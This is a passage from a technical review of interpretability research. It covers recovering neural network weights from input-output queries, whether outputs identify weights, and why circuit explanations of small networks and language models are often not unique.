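
The percentages in the first row count only weights that can affect the output. They look much better than the coverage below them because most of the weights are in the first layer, which has hundreds or thousands of inputs and is the easiest to recover. In the smaller digits network, the first layer has 6,272 of the 6,728 weights. The method recovered all the relevant weights in that network's first four layers but only 85 to 93 percent in each of the last four hidden layers. Even one missing weight can matter a great deal, as one in the fourth layer of the photograph network affected the output on 23 percent of inputs.

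The copies are accurate on about three quarters of random inputs, in which each pixel value can range from −1,000 to 1,000. Images make up a tiny part of this input space, so the figures do not show how accurate the copies are on photographs or digits.

Some of the missing weights cannot be recovered with any number of queries of this kind. If an earlier unit is off everywhere along a later unit's boundary, the later unit's kinks give no information about the weight between them, even though that weight affects the output at other inputs where both units are on. In a separate test on the smaller digits network, the team attacked each layer with all the earlier layers given correctly. Doubling the number of kinks reduced the number of reachable weights that the search missed from 11 to 5, but the number of unreachable weights stayed at 8.

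A unit that is on for every input leaves no kink in the function. The method absorbs it into the function's linear part, so the copy can give the right outputs without containing that unit. This does not affect prediction, but it matters to someone who wants a list of the network's intermediate steps, because the unit cannot be distinguished from the rest using the outputs.

Reconstruction of the 16-unit network failed at the seventh layer, where the team recovered only 12 of the 16 units, and those with low precision. When all earlier layers were given correctly, the same method had recovered at least 93 percent of the relevant weights in each deeper layer. The main obstacle therefore seems to be accumulated rounding errors rather than a lack of information in the outputs. Liu and colleagues come to the same conclusion.

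### The assumptions, and what later work relaxed

These recoveries depend on several conditions, none of which a commercial chatbot meets. The network consists only of fully connected ReLU layers, and the experimenter knows the number of layers and the number of units in each. The experimenter can submit any list of numbers as an input and gets back the complete raw output, computed with 64-bit precision.

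The outputs must be measured precisely because a kink appears as a small difference between much larger numbers. In the one-input example, the difference was 0.4 and the outputs were about 6. An error of 10 percent in each output, which would not be unusual for a protein measurement, would hide that difference. A larger step would make the difference easier to see, but in a deep network the step would often cross other kinks.

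Shen and colleagues removed the assumption that the architecture is known. They guess the width of a layer, start the recovery, and check for signs that the guess was wrong. If the guess is too large by three units, the recovered weights of the next layer end in exactly three zeros. Another test identifies the last hidden layer, which gives the depth. They report complete recoveries of a range of ReLU networks. Hiding the architecture is therefore weak protection for such networks, although the method still requires raw outputs and free choice of inputs.

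Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, studied lower-precision arithmetic. Earlier methods usually used one output at a time, but many networks have several. When a single hidden unit switches, the slopes of each output change by a multiple of the same list of numbers. Each output therefore gives a separate estimate of the unit's weights, and combining the estimates reduces the effect of rounding without extra queries. The improvement was clearest at 32-bit precision. They also tested 16-bit arithmetic, where it becomes hard to tell whether two nearby inputs lie on the same side of every boundary.

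Other researchers have tried to work without numerical outputs. If a network returns only the most likely class, an experimenter can still trace the line where its answer changes, and this line also bends where a hidden unit switches. Liu and colleagues note that such methods had not gone beyond the first few layers.

### What attention layers reveal

Language models also contain attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Each layer has several heads, and each head computes a weighted sum of the tokens' contributions, with weights that add up to 1. The weights vary smoothly with the input, so there are no kinks to look for, but a different method works.

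Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed a single attention head that outputs one number in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*. Each token is a list of d numbers. A d × d table W determines how the head divides its weight among the tokens, and a list v of d numbers determines what each token contributes. They proved that d² + d queries are enough to recover W and v exactly, as long as v isn't zero.

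The proof uses very short inputs. A single token gets the full weight whatever W is, so the output depends only on v. With two tokens, the output shows how the head divides its weight between them. Suppose each token is one number. If the token 1 on its own gives an output of 2, then v = 2. If the sequence 2, 1 gives 3.5, the head has mixed contributions of 4 and 2, so the weights must be 0.75 and 0.25. The ratio of the weights for this input is e^W. That ratio is 3, so W = ln 3, or about 1.1.

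With several heads, the output is the sum of their contributions, which can't always be separated. If two heads have the same W, they divide their weight identically, and the output depends only on the sum of their v's. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore conclude that the parameters of multi-head attention are not identifiable in general. Kim and Kim (2026) show in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* that this is the only obstacle to recovering W and v for each head. They merge heads with the same W and drop any merged head whose contributions cancel. If H heads remain, 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries recover all of them, up to their order. For 12 heads and d = 768, as in an attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 language model, that is about 28 million queries.

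The theorem assumes exact outputs. Kim and Kim also show that an error in the outputs can grow by a factor that depends on the network, and that requiring the heads to differ does not limit this factor in general. Both papers allow tokens to be arbitrary lists of numbers, whereas a user of a language model must choose from a fixed vocabulary. Both also extend their results, under further conditions, to a single-layer Transformer (the type of network behind most language models). Neither proof covers the dozens of layers in a language model.

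### When the output determines the weights

These methods show that recovery works for some networks. A more basic question is whether knowing the output for every possible input would determine the weights uniquely. Charles Fefferman's *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994) gave an early and influential answer for networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of the ReLU. According to *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026), Fefferman showed that under certain conditions these outputs determine the network's architecture and weights, apart from standard changes such as reordering the units.

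Grillo and Montúfar address the same question for ReLU networks. They call a setting of the weights and constants identifiable if every other setting that computes the same function differs only by reordering and rescaling the hidden units. They prove that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has identifiable settings. These include an open region of settings, so a network in that region stays identifiable after any small enough change to its weights and constants.

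The word "most" in the title refers to architectures. The theorem does not show that most settings of the weights are identifiable, or that training tends to find identifiable ones. It establishes the number of independent ways to change the function, which is the number of weights and constants minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the function. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output has 25 weights and constants and six hidden units, which leaves 19.

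One might expect ambiguity to arise only in networks with superfluous units. Grillo and Montúfar show that it also occurs in minimal networks, from which no unit can be removed without changing the function. A chain with one unit in each of two layers is enough to see how this can happen:

h = max(0, x − 1)

output = max(0, h − 2)

The output is the same as max(0, x − 3). Here is another chain with the same output:

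h = max(0, x − 2)

output = max(0, h − 1)

Removing either unit would leave a constant output, so neither is superfluous. But the hidden value h can start to rise anywhere up to x = 3 without changing the output, if the second unit's constant is adjusted to match. At x = 2.5, h is 1.5 in the first chain and 0.5 in the second. The kink in h does not appear in the output because the second unit is off there. The same ambiguity would remain if the weights were slightly different. Grillo and Montúfar prove that a single architecture can have both whole regions of identifiable settings and whole regions of minimal settings that are not identifiable.

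Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, work out when a kink can be hidden in this way. In a typical network with two hidden layers, the function determines the boundary of a first-layer unit if at least one second-layer unit is on somewhere along that boundary. If every second-layer unit is off along the whole boundary, it may be possible to change the first-layer unit without changing the function. They also construct networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable by itself but the whole network is not, so checking a reconstruction two layers at a time could miss an ambiguity.

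Reading h at x = 2.5 would distinguish the two chains, which no number of outputs could do. Even when the outputs contain all the information, reading hidden values reduces the number of queries needed.

### The value of reading the hidden layers

*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) shows how many queries are enough for networks with analytic units, such as tanh. A unit is analytic if a power series describes it near every point. Suppose an architecture has q weights and constants. For almost any choice of 2q + 1 inputs, if two networks with that architecture give the same outputs on those inputs, they give the same outputs on every input.

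The theorem resembles the rule that n + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree n. Two networks have 2q unknown numbers between them, q each. Each new query can rule out some of the pairs of different networks whose outputs have matched so far, and after 2q + 1 queries no such pairs remain. The bound is close to the best possible in general, because Sarangi and colleagues found networks of sine units, and whole ranges of inputs, for which 2q − 2 queries are not enough.

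Far fewer queries suffice if the experimenter can read the activations of every hidden layer. For almost all weights, the number of queries needed is one more than the width of the widest layer, counting the inputs as a layer but not the outputs. This result requires an activation function such as tanh, for which a unit's value determines the sum that went into it. The experimenter then knows each layer's inputs and the sums they produced, and can find the weights by solving linear equations. In the network with widths 2-3-3-1, a unit in the second hidden layer has three incoming weights and a constant. Four queries give four equations for these four unknowns, and the same queries are enough for every other unit.

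| Widths | Weights and constants (q) | Queries with outputs only | Queries with all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-3-3-1 | 25 | 51 | 4 |
| 10-100-100-1 | 11,301 | 22,603 | 101 |
| 784, eight layers of 8, 1 | 6,793 | 13,587 | 785 |

The columns give the numbers that Sarangi and colleagues prove sufficient for smooth units. Outputs alone determine the function for all settings of the weights. Activations determine the weights themselves for almost all settings, and this result comes with a simple procedure for finding them. The result for outputs guarantees only that the function is unique, and finding it may be very hard. This is partly why the 13,587 queries in the last row are so far below the 300 million that Liu and colleagues used on a ReLU network of the same shape. Liu's method has to find thousands of kinks and measure the output in many directions around each one.

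The reduction in queries is even larger for attention. For 12 attention layers with 12 heads each and d = 768, without the other components of a language model, the general bound is about 57 million queries when the experimenter can read only the final outputs. If the experimenter can read the complete output of every layer, 19,201 well-chosen queries are enough for almost all settings, and this number does not grow with the number of layers.

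Someone who can read every activation in a neural network can usually read the weights too, and then needs no queries. The comparison is therefore more useful as a guide to how much intermediate measurements help. The equivalent in a cell would be measuring every protein in a pathway at once and without error. The macrophage data for LEMBAS fell far short of this, so the theorem's reduction in queries doesn't carry over to those data.

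### Why no fixed set of queries works for every ReLU network

For ReLU networks, Sarangi and colleagues prove that no finite set of queries can identify every function. Their proof uses three units to build a "hat", a function that is zero everywhere except for a small peak:

max(0, x − c + ε) − 2·max(0, x − c) + max(0, x − c − ε)

The hat function peaks at x = c with height ε and is zero at any distance greater than ε from c. Suppose the queries are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Two hats with c = 0.55, one with ε = 0.04 and the other with ε = 0.02, both give zero on every query but differ at 0.55. If more queries are added, a narrower hat will still give zero on all of them.

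The theorem is consistent with the successful recoveries because it is about a set of queries chosen in advance that has to work for every network. Liu and colleagues choose each query based on the network's earlier outputs, and their queries need to work only for the network they are reconstructing. In the example with two hidden units, an experimenter who has found both kinks can query three points on each of the three straight pieces, though a different two-unit network would need different points. The nine outputs leave only one possible function, because the network has no third unit to make another kink.

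Even when queries are chosen one by one, they can miss part of what a network computes. If a three-unit network has output zero for every query so far, it may compute zero everywhere, or it may compute a hat function, a triangular bump that is nonzero only between the queries. Knowing the architecture helps only when the experimenter has accounted for all the units, and in a deep network some units may switch on or off only in small regions that the search never reaches.

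Liu and colleagues also aim for a small error on most inputs rather than an identical function, and a narrow hat affects very few inputs. Sarangi and colleagues prove that even random queries can achieve this weaker goal. For a ReLU network with widths 2-3-3-1, their formula gives about 570,000 queries if only the outputs are observed, or about 160,000 if all activations are. With 99 percent probability, any network of the same architecture that matches the original on these queries also matches its output on at least 99 percent of inputs drawn in the same way. These numbers are upper limits on the queries needed, and far fewer may be enough in practice.

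Reading the activations helps much less here than the difference between 51 and 4 would suggest. When a ReLU is off, its value is zero, so the experimenter learns only that its input sum was not positive. A ReLU therefore gives an exact equation for its weights only on queries where it is on, whereas a tanh unit gives one on every query.

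## Networks that compute XOR: counting the explanations that fit

Recovering a network's weights does not determine what its hidden values represent. Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there could be only one. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption on networks small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit. They asked whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one passes the field's usual tests.

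### Two strategies and their tests

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The test of a circuit is its circuit error, the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the whole network's. In the two-unit XOR network, p = max(0, x₁ + x₂), q = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the output is p − 2q, with any output above ½ counted as 1. A circuit with p alone is wrong on one of the four possible inputs, when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, so its circuit error is 0.25, while a circuit with both p and q has an error of zero.

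Méloux and colleagues interpreted a circuit by assigning each unit a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They worked forward from the inputs, layer by layer, looking for a cut-off that divides each unit's values into "off" and "on" so that they match its gate. In the example, p is an OR gate (on when at least one input is on), q is an AND gate (on when both are), and the output is "p and not q".

The other strategy is to choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR works out whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and answers 1 if the first is true and the second is false. The researcher proposes a place in the network for each of these two intermediate results and tests it with an interchange intervention. This involves patching a unit's activation from one input (the source) into a run on another (the base), making the same swap in the algorithm,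 and comparing the two answers. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the two answers agree.

Placing "both inputs are on" in q gives an accuracy of 1. For instance, copying q from the source (1, 1) into the base (1, 0) changes the network's output from 1 to −1, which counts as 0. The algorithm's answer also changes from 1 to 0.

The test also catches the mistake of placing "both inputs are on" in unit c of the three-unit XOR network, whose output is a + b + 0·c. The accuracy is then only 11 out of 16:

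| Base | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer | Sources that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 if the source is (1, 1), otherwise 1 | 3 of 4 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 if the source is (1, 1), otherwise 1 | 3 of 4 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 if the source is (1, 1), otherwise 1 | 1 of 4 |

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. It contained 85 circuits with zero error. The circuits averaged 535.8 consistent logic-gate readings each, or 45,543 in total. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect alignments with the network, including some for each algorithm. The tests therefore did not determine which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it is.

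The team repeated the search on many networks with different starting weights and layer widths. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no valid explanation. The circuit figures are too low because the program considered only circuits that omitted more than 30 percent of the network. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

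The team also trained networks with three units per layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once, with a separate output for each gate. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but did not change significantly beyond that. It probably fell because a network that computes several gates has fewer spare units for each one.

Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several valid explanations. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that training built the proposed algorithm.

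The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units, three layers of three units and one output. It had too many circuits to enumerate, so they searched only the part from the first three-unit layer to the output and found 3,209 valid circuits. The whole network has at least as many, because joining each of these to the complete first part gives a valid circuit for the whole network.

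### Why known weights don't settle the interpretation

These results are compatible with recovering a network's weights from its outputs. The weights determine how the network responds to any input or intervention, but an explanation is much coarser. It leaves out some of the units, divides continuous values into "on" and "off", and describes what remains as logic gates. The weights don't determine these choices, so several explanations can fit the same weights.

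Méloux and colleagues list some of the explanations for a second XOR network, which had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings. The 24 readings of one circuit use only six different settings of the cut-offs. Each setting gives four readings, which differ only in how a gate would respond to combinations of values that never occur. The three-unit network has the same ambiguity. Its output is on when a or b is on, and a and b are never on together, so both OR and XOR describe the output gate correctly. An intervention that sets both a and b to 1 can distinguish them, because the output is then 2, which counts as on and fits only OR.

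The algorithms found in the second network were also more alike than their number suggests. Of 56 candidate formulas for XOR, four aligned perfectly with the network, in 12 different ways. One of the four was "at least one input is on, and not both", and another was "not (both or neither)". These are the same formula with "on" and "off" swapped in the intermediate steps. The other two add a redundant step. All four formulas use whether both inputs are on and whether at least one is, or the opposites of these, as intermediate results. The first result was always in the same unit, while the second could be in either of two others. So someone looking for hidden intermediates would have learned a good deal from this network, even though its explanation was not unique.

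The number of circuits is also inflated, because the tests did not require every part of a circuit to be necessary. In the three-unit network, a and b are enough, but adding c, connected to the first input, the second or both, also gives zero error, so one perfect circuit is counted as four. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove these redundant versions. However, Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity was not enough to single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

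Another weakness is that they ran each circuit as a standalone network. This amounts to setting every other unit to zero, which may be an unusual value for that unit. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found that setting 12 selected neurons to zero in the language model Qwen3-0.6B reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27 percent. Replacing the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the answer depended on, and there was no sign that it removed information about a particular city. Whether a circuit works on its own can likewise depend on what replaces the missing parts.

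XOR has only four input combinations, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Networks with several tasks had fewer explanations that fit, which suggests that richer behaviour rules more of them out. The digit classifier is weak evidence against this, since the part that the team searched was as small as the XOR networks. The team acknowledges that its toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks needs to show why.

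### Interventions that activate a dormant pathway

An interchange intervention can succeed by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for interventions on directions across several units. Their small example has one input x and three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + h₃

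The output always equals x. Only h₃ carries the signal, because h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always zero without intervention. Suppose a researcher looks for x in the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. Copying the value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 raises h₁ and h₂ by 2 each. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as the researcher would expect if the direction normally carried x. But the intervention used a difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, to change h₂, which is zero in every normal run.

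Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and argue that it should be common in language models. They found an apparent case in GPT-2, in a layer that, according to earlier work, plays a negligible role in the task. Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect are especially prone to it, because the search can create a variable that the network wasn't using.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They point out that the proposed test for an illusion would also classify the obviously correct answer, h₃ alone, as one. The test removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and checks whether the intervention still works. When they applied it to h₃, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5. In their view, the small network can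 be described in two ways, just as either positive term in x − x + x can count as the copy of x. They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2, because interchange intervention accuracy in the layers concerned was at most 4.2 percent, which they regard as a failure to find any structure.

Both sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what an explanation is for. The direction across h₁ and h₂ is a good explanation if it only has to predict what happens when someone changes the network, but a wrong one if it has to identify which intermediate step carried the signal in an ordinary run. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

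Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions often produce values outside a network's normal range. They found this with three common methods. Suppose that two units' values always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first value from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from zero and so outside the circle. Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a hidden pathway and seem to confirm a false hypothesis. Whether it is harmless or misleading depends on the claim being tested. Setting a and b both to 1 in the three-unit XOR network correctly shows how the output gate would respond, but it isn't evidence about ordinary runs, in which the two are never on together.

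### Stricter tests, or looser expectations

Méloux and colleagues discuss two main responses to their results. The pragmatic one is to accept several explanations if each helps predict or control the network. This works best when the purpose is clear in advance. An engineer who wants to change a network's answer may be content with any of several circuits, but the problem remains for anyone who wants to know which intermediate steps the network computed.

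The stricter response draws on causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. It treats the network as a detailed causal model and the algorithm as a simple one, and compares the effects of corresponding interventions on the two. The full theory requires the simple model to account for every state of the detailed one, and it requires a causal reason for leaving any component out. The usual accuracy score covers only the units a researcher has chosen to align. Requiring full causal abstraction would exclude some of the explanations in the count, though nobody has shown that it would leave only one.

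In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) use causal abstraction to address the easier question of whether two networks share an interpretation, whatever it may be. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task. If the networks share an interpretation, a variant's internal values should resemble the other network's about as often as they resemble its original's. The score is 1 when this comparison cannot tell the networks apart and 0 when it always can.

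Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six procedures for this task by hand and made 100 networks for each. Networks with different sorting procedures had an average score of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with networks that counted. On a language task, the average score was 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia model families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The method can therefore group networks without requiring a choice among the many descriptions of each. For language models, however, it relies on earlier circuit studies to identify which components don't matter. Sun and Toneva also stress that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction.

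### Different circuits in language models

Circuits found in language models also vary, but the cause can be a change in the data sample or the method's settings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this estimation error as a separate problem from non-identifiability, in which incompatible explanations fit the same evidence equally well. Better sampling can reduce estimation error, but it does not resolve non-identifiability.

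Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of words, and the team varied only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits with an algorithm that goes through the connections one by one and removes those that barely affect the output. In the largest model, two circuits extracted using words of similar frequency shared on average only 38.5 percent of their combined connections.

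Most of these differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Connections that the algorithm selected for only one frequency band improved performance on the other bands by 81 to 97 percent as much as on that band. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests found separate mechanisms in those networks. They conclude that the extraction algorithm picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

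In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes that such circuits are interchangeable. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, such as how to measure success and how to remove components, using only options from published software. The model, GPT-2 small, had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their combined connections, and their agreement in function was barely above chance. About 48 percent of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers and 44 percent mainly in its late layers. The circuits disagree even more than different algorithms' reconstructions of the Wnt pathway do.

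The two studies conflict less than they seem to. All of Makou's circuits kept at least 73 percent of the model's accuracy, whereas a third of Mahale's had only 10 of a possible 32,491 connections. Two circuits that each capture a small part of the computation can differ in function without being rival explanations of the whole. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27 percent of pairs still differed in which layers were mainly responsible, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. Mahale's study covers one model and one task.

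Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons instead of choosing an extraction algorithm. The questions had two steps, and copying in the neurons' values from a question about the first step could make the model give the intermediate answer instead of the final one. Copying all 12 neurons' values had this effect for 28 questions in three models. For 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the effect alone. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model only slightly favoured the right answer, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it favoured the right answer more strongly. This suggests that rival explanations are easiest to find where a small intervention is enough to change the answer, but Yavuz chose the dividing line between the two groups after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test.

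### One task, several mechanisms

A model may also solve different examples of the same task in different ways. There are then several correct explanations, and a search for a single circuit will merge them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing two tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the model with every component ablated. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its connections, 15 percent came only from the addition circuit, 55 percent only from the box circuit and 28 percent from both. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit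 is a single mechanism.

They then compared variants of the same task, such as questions about the first and the eighth object in a list. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, the circuits worked in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. The last 7 are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, because a one-way result could also mean that one circuit contains the other. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which connections matter for each one, then looking for a circuit in each group.

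Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with the instability directly. They delete examples from a dataset at random, run a circuit-finding algorithm on what remains, and repeat this many times. A component enters the final circuit only if the share of runs that select it exceeds a threshold τ. If p is the probability of deleting each example, they prove that the decision will stay the same, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, after any r additions, removals or replacements in the dataset, where

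r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, for instance, r is 5. The method leaves out components on which the runs disagree too much. In tests on GPT-2, the certified circuits had up to 80 percent fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. In image classifiers, they were up to 56 percent more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images.

The guarantee covers small changes to the data while the circuit-finding algorithm stays the same. Another algorithm could produce a different circuit that is just as stable. If the dataset mixes examples that the model solves in two different ways, as in the experiment with addition and boxes, the certified circuit could reliably contain parts of both mechanisms.

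## Searching for paths in networks whose wiring is known

Like PathLinker, an algorithm that looks for circuits has to pick a small connected part out of a very large graph. Unlike PathLinker's interactome, the map of a fully connected network rules out no connections, and each extra layer multiplies the number of paths. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 128 units has about 1.6 billion paths to each output.

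PathLinker's weights estimate the probability that an interaction exists, and they do not change with the signal the cell receives. In a trained neural network, every connection is known to exist, but a researcher needs to know how much it matters on a particular input.

### What one path contributes

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, give each path an exact share of the output. They start from a baseline input, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the real input. The position on the line is α, which runs from 0 to 1. At each position, every connection has a slope: the change in the receiving unit for a small change in the sending unit. The product of the slopes along a path is the effect that travels by that path alone. If the path begins at input i and its connections have slopes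 s₁ to s_L, its contribution is

C(path) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ s₁(α) · s₂(α) · … · s_L(α) dα

where xᵢ is the value of that input and xᵢ′ its value in the baseline.

The contributions of all paths add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline. By the chain rule, a small step along the line from the baseline to the real input changes the output by the sum of the effects along every path, and adding up the steps gives the whole change. The contributions of the paths through a unit add up to that unit's contribution, and the contributions of a layer's units add up to the change in the output. PathLinker's scores do not add up to the strength of a signal.

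The formula is older, and other researchers used it on language models in 2020. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues added a way to compare paths, connections and units on a single scale, and an exact search for the strongest paths.

### Two routes that cancel

Their smallest example has two inputs, a and b, and a hidden unit c that multiplies them:

c = a·b

d = a + b − c

If 2 stands for "on" and 0 for "off", d computes XOR. Each input has a direct path to d and another through c.

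With a baseline of zero, the inputs at position α are αa and αb. On the path a→c→d, the slope of c with respect to a is αb, and the slope of d with respect to c is −1. This path therefore contributes a times the integral of −αb, which is −ab/2. The direct path from a contributes a. The table gives the values when both inputs are on, along with two measurements of the same paths made by patching them to the baseline.

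| Path | Contribution | Effect of the path when all others are present | Effect of the path when all others are absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| a→d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a→c→d | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| b→c→d | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| b→d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 0 | −4 | 4 |

The output is 0, so only the contributions have the right sum. A product is zero if either factor is zero, so patching one path at a time counts the whole product twice, and testing each path alone omits it. Each path's contribution includes half of the product. In this example, the contribution equals the Shapley value, which is the path's average effect over every combination of other paths being present or absent, but the two can differ in other networks.

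The two routes from unit a cancel, so its total contribution is zero even though a affects the output. Turning a on adds 2 to the output when b is off and subtracts 2 when b is on, and these effects average to zero. An ablation would reveal a's effect, because setting a to zero with b on raises the output from 0 to 2.

Keeping only a few strong paths causes a different mistake. All four paths here are equally strong, and a reconstruction with just the two direct ones would predict an output of 4 instead of 0. A cell can also have cancelling routes, but PathLinker can't detect them because its edges have no signs.

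### Finding the strongest of 10²⁸ paths

At a single position on the line, a path's contribution is the product of the slopes along it, so PathLinker's method works almost unchanged, with the logarithms of the absolute slopes as lengths. A standard algorithm then finds the k longest paths instead of the k shortest, which is safe because the network has no loops.

This method fails when slopes are averaged over positions. Suppose a path has two connections. The first has a slope of 1 in the first half of the line and 0 in the second half, and the second has the reverse. Each has an average slope of ½, but their product is zero at every position. The path therefore contributes nothing, which fixed lengths for each connection cannot express.

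Liu, Ganguli and colleagues use a best-first search instead. It builds paths one connection at a time. For each unfinished path, it calculates an upper limit on the size of the contribution that any completion of that path could make, and it always extends the path with the highest limit. Suppose an input changes by 1 and feeds units g and h with slopes of 3 and 2. The strongest continuations to the output have slopes of 0.5 from g and −1 from h. No path through g can contribute more than 1.5 in absolute value, and no path through h can contribute more than 2. The search extends h first, finds a path that contributes −2, and returns it as the strongest without exploring g further.

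When the line has many positions, the algorithm finds the strongest continuation at each position separately and adds up the results to get an upper limit. This limit can be too high, because different continuations may be strongest at different positions, but it is never too low. A loose limit therefore slows the search without changing the ranking.

The largest test used a digit classifier with 12 hidden layers of 128 units, which has about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths. The search found the 100,000 strongest in 11 minutes on a laptop. A simpler method keeps the most important units in each layer and connects them. Even with three hidden layers, it had to list about 10,000 times as many paths as requested before its list included all the strongest ones. Choosing the most important connections in each layer instead reduced this to about 100 times as many.

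Unlike the standard algorithm for k longest paths, the search is not guaranteed to finish in reasonable time. The 12-layer test also needed 80 gigabytes of memory. In the language model GPT-2 small, a single table of slopes between two layers would take 2.5 terabytes, so a search over single units would have to calculate slopes as it goes.

### Cancellation in a digit classifier and a model of the retina

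The team used the method to explain why a first-layer unit in a classifier with three hidden layers is active on many images of the digit 3 but contributes almost nothing to the score for "3". The unit's 16,384 paths to that score were strong, but their effects nearly cancelled. Their positive and negative totals were about as large as in cases where the unit had a big effect on the output, but here the two were nearly equal in size.

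The researchers had picked this unit because it was active and had little effect, so they also checked the rest of the layer. For each unit, they divided the total size of its contributions by their net effect. This ratio was roughly three times as large when they counted whole paths as when they counted only the unit's connections to the next layer. Two more networks with different starting weights gave almost the same result. A method that scores one connection at a time therefore misses much of the cancellation.

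They also tested the contributions by patching all of the unit's positive paths at once, or all of its negative ones, and the output changed by close to the predicted amount. The baseline had little effect on the ranking. With a grey, white or average image instead of the black one, the lists of strongest paths generally overlapped by more than 80 percent.

In a three-layer classifier, less than 0.1 percent of the paths accounted for half of the output, compared with about 1 percent of the connections and nearly 10 percent of the units in a layer. The team concludes that the computation is sparser at the level of paths. But 0.1 percent of 1.6 billion paths is 1.6 million, while 10 percent of a layer is 13 units. A description in terms of paths can therefore be much longer than one in terms of units, even though it includes a smaller fraction of the total.

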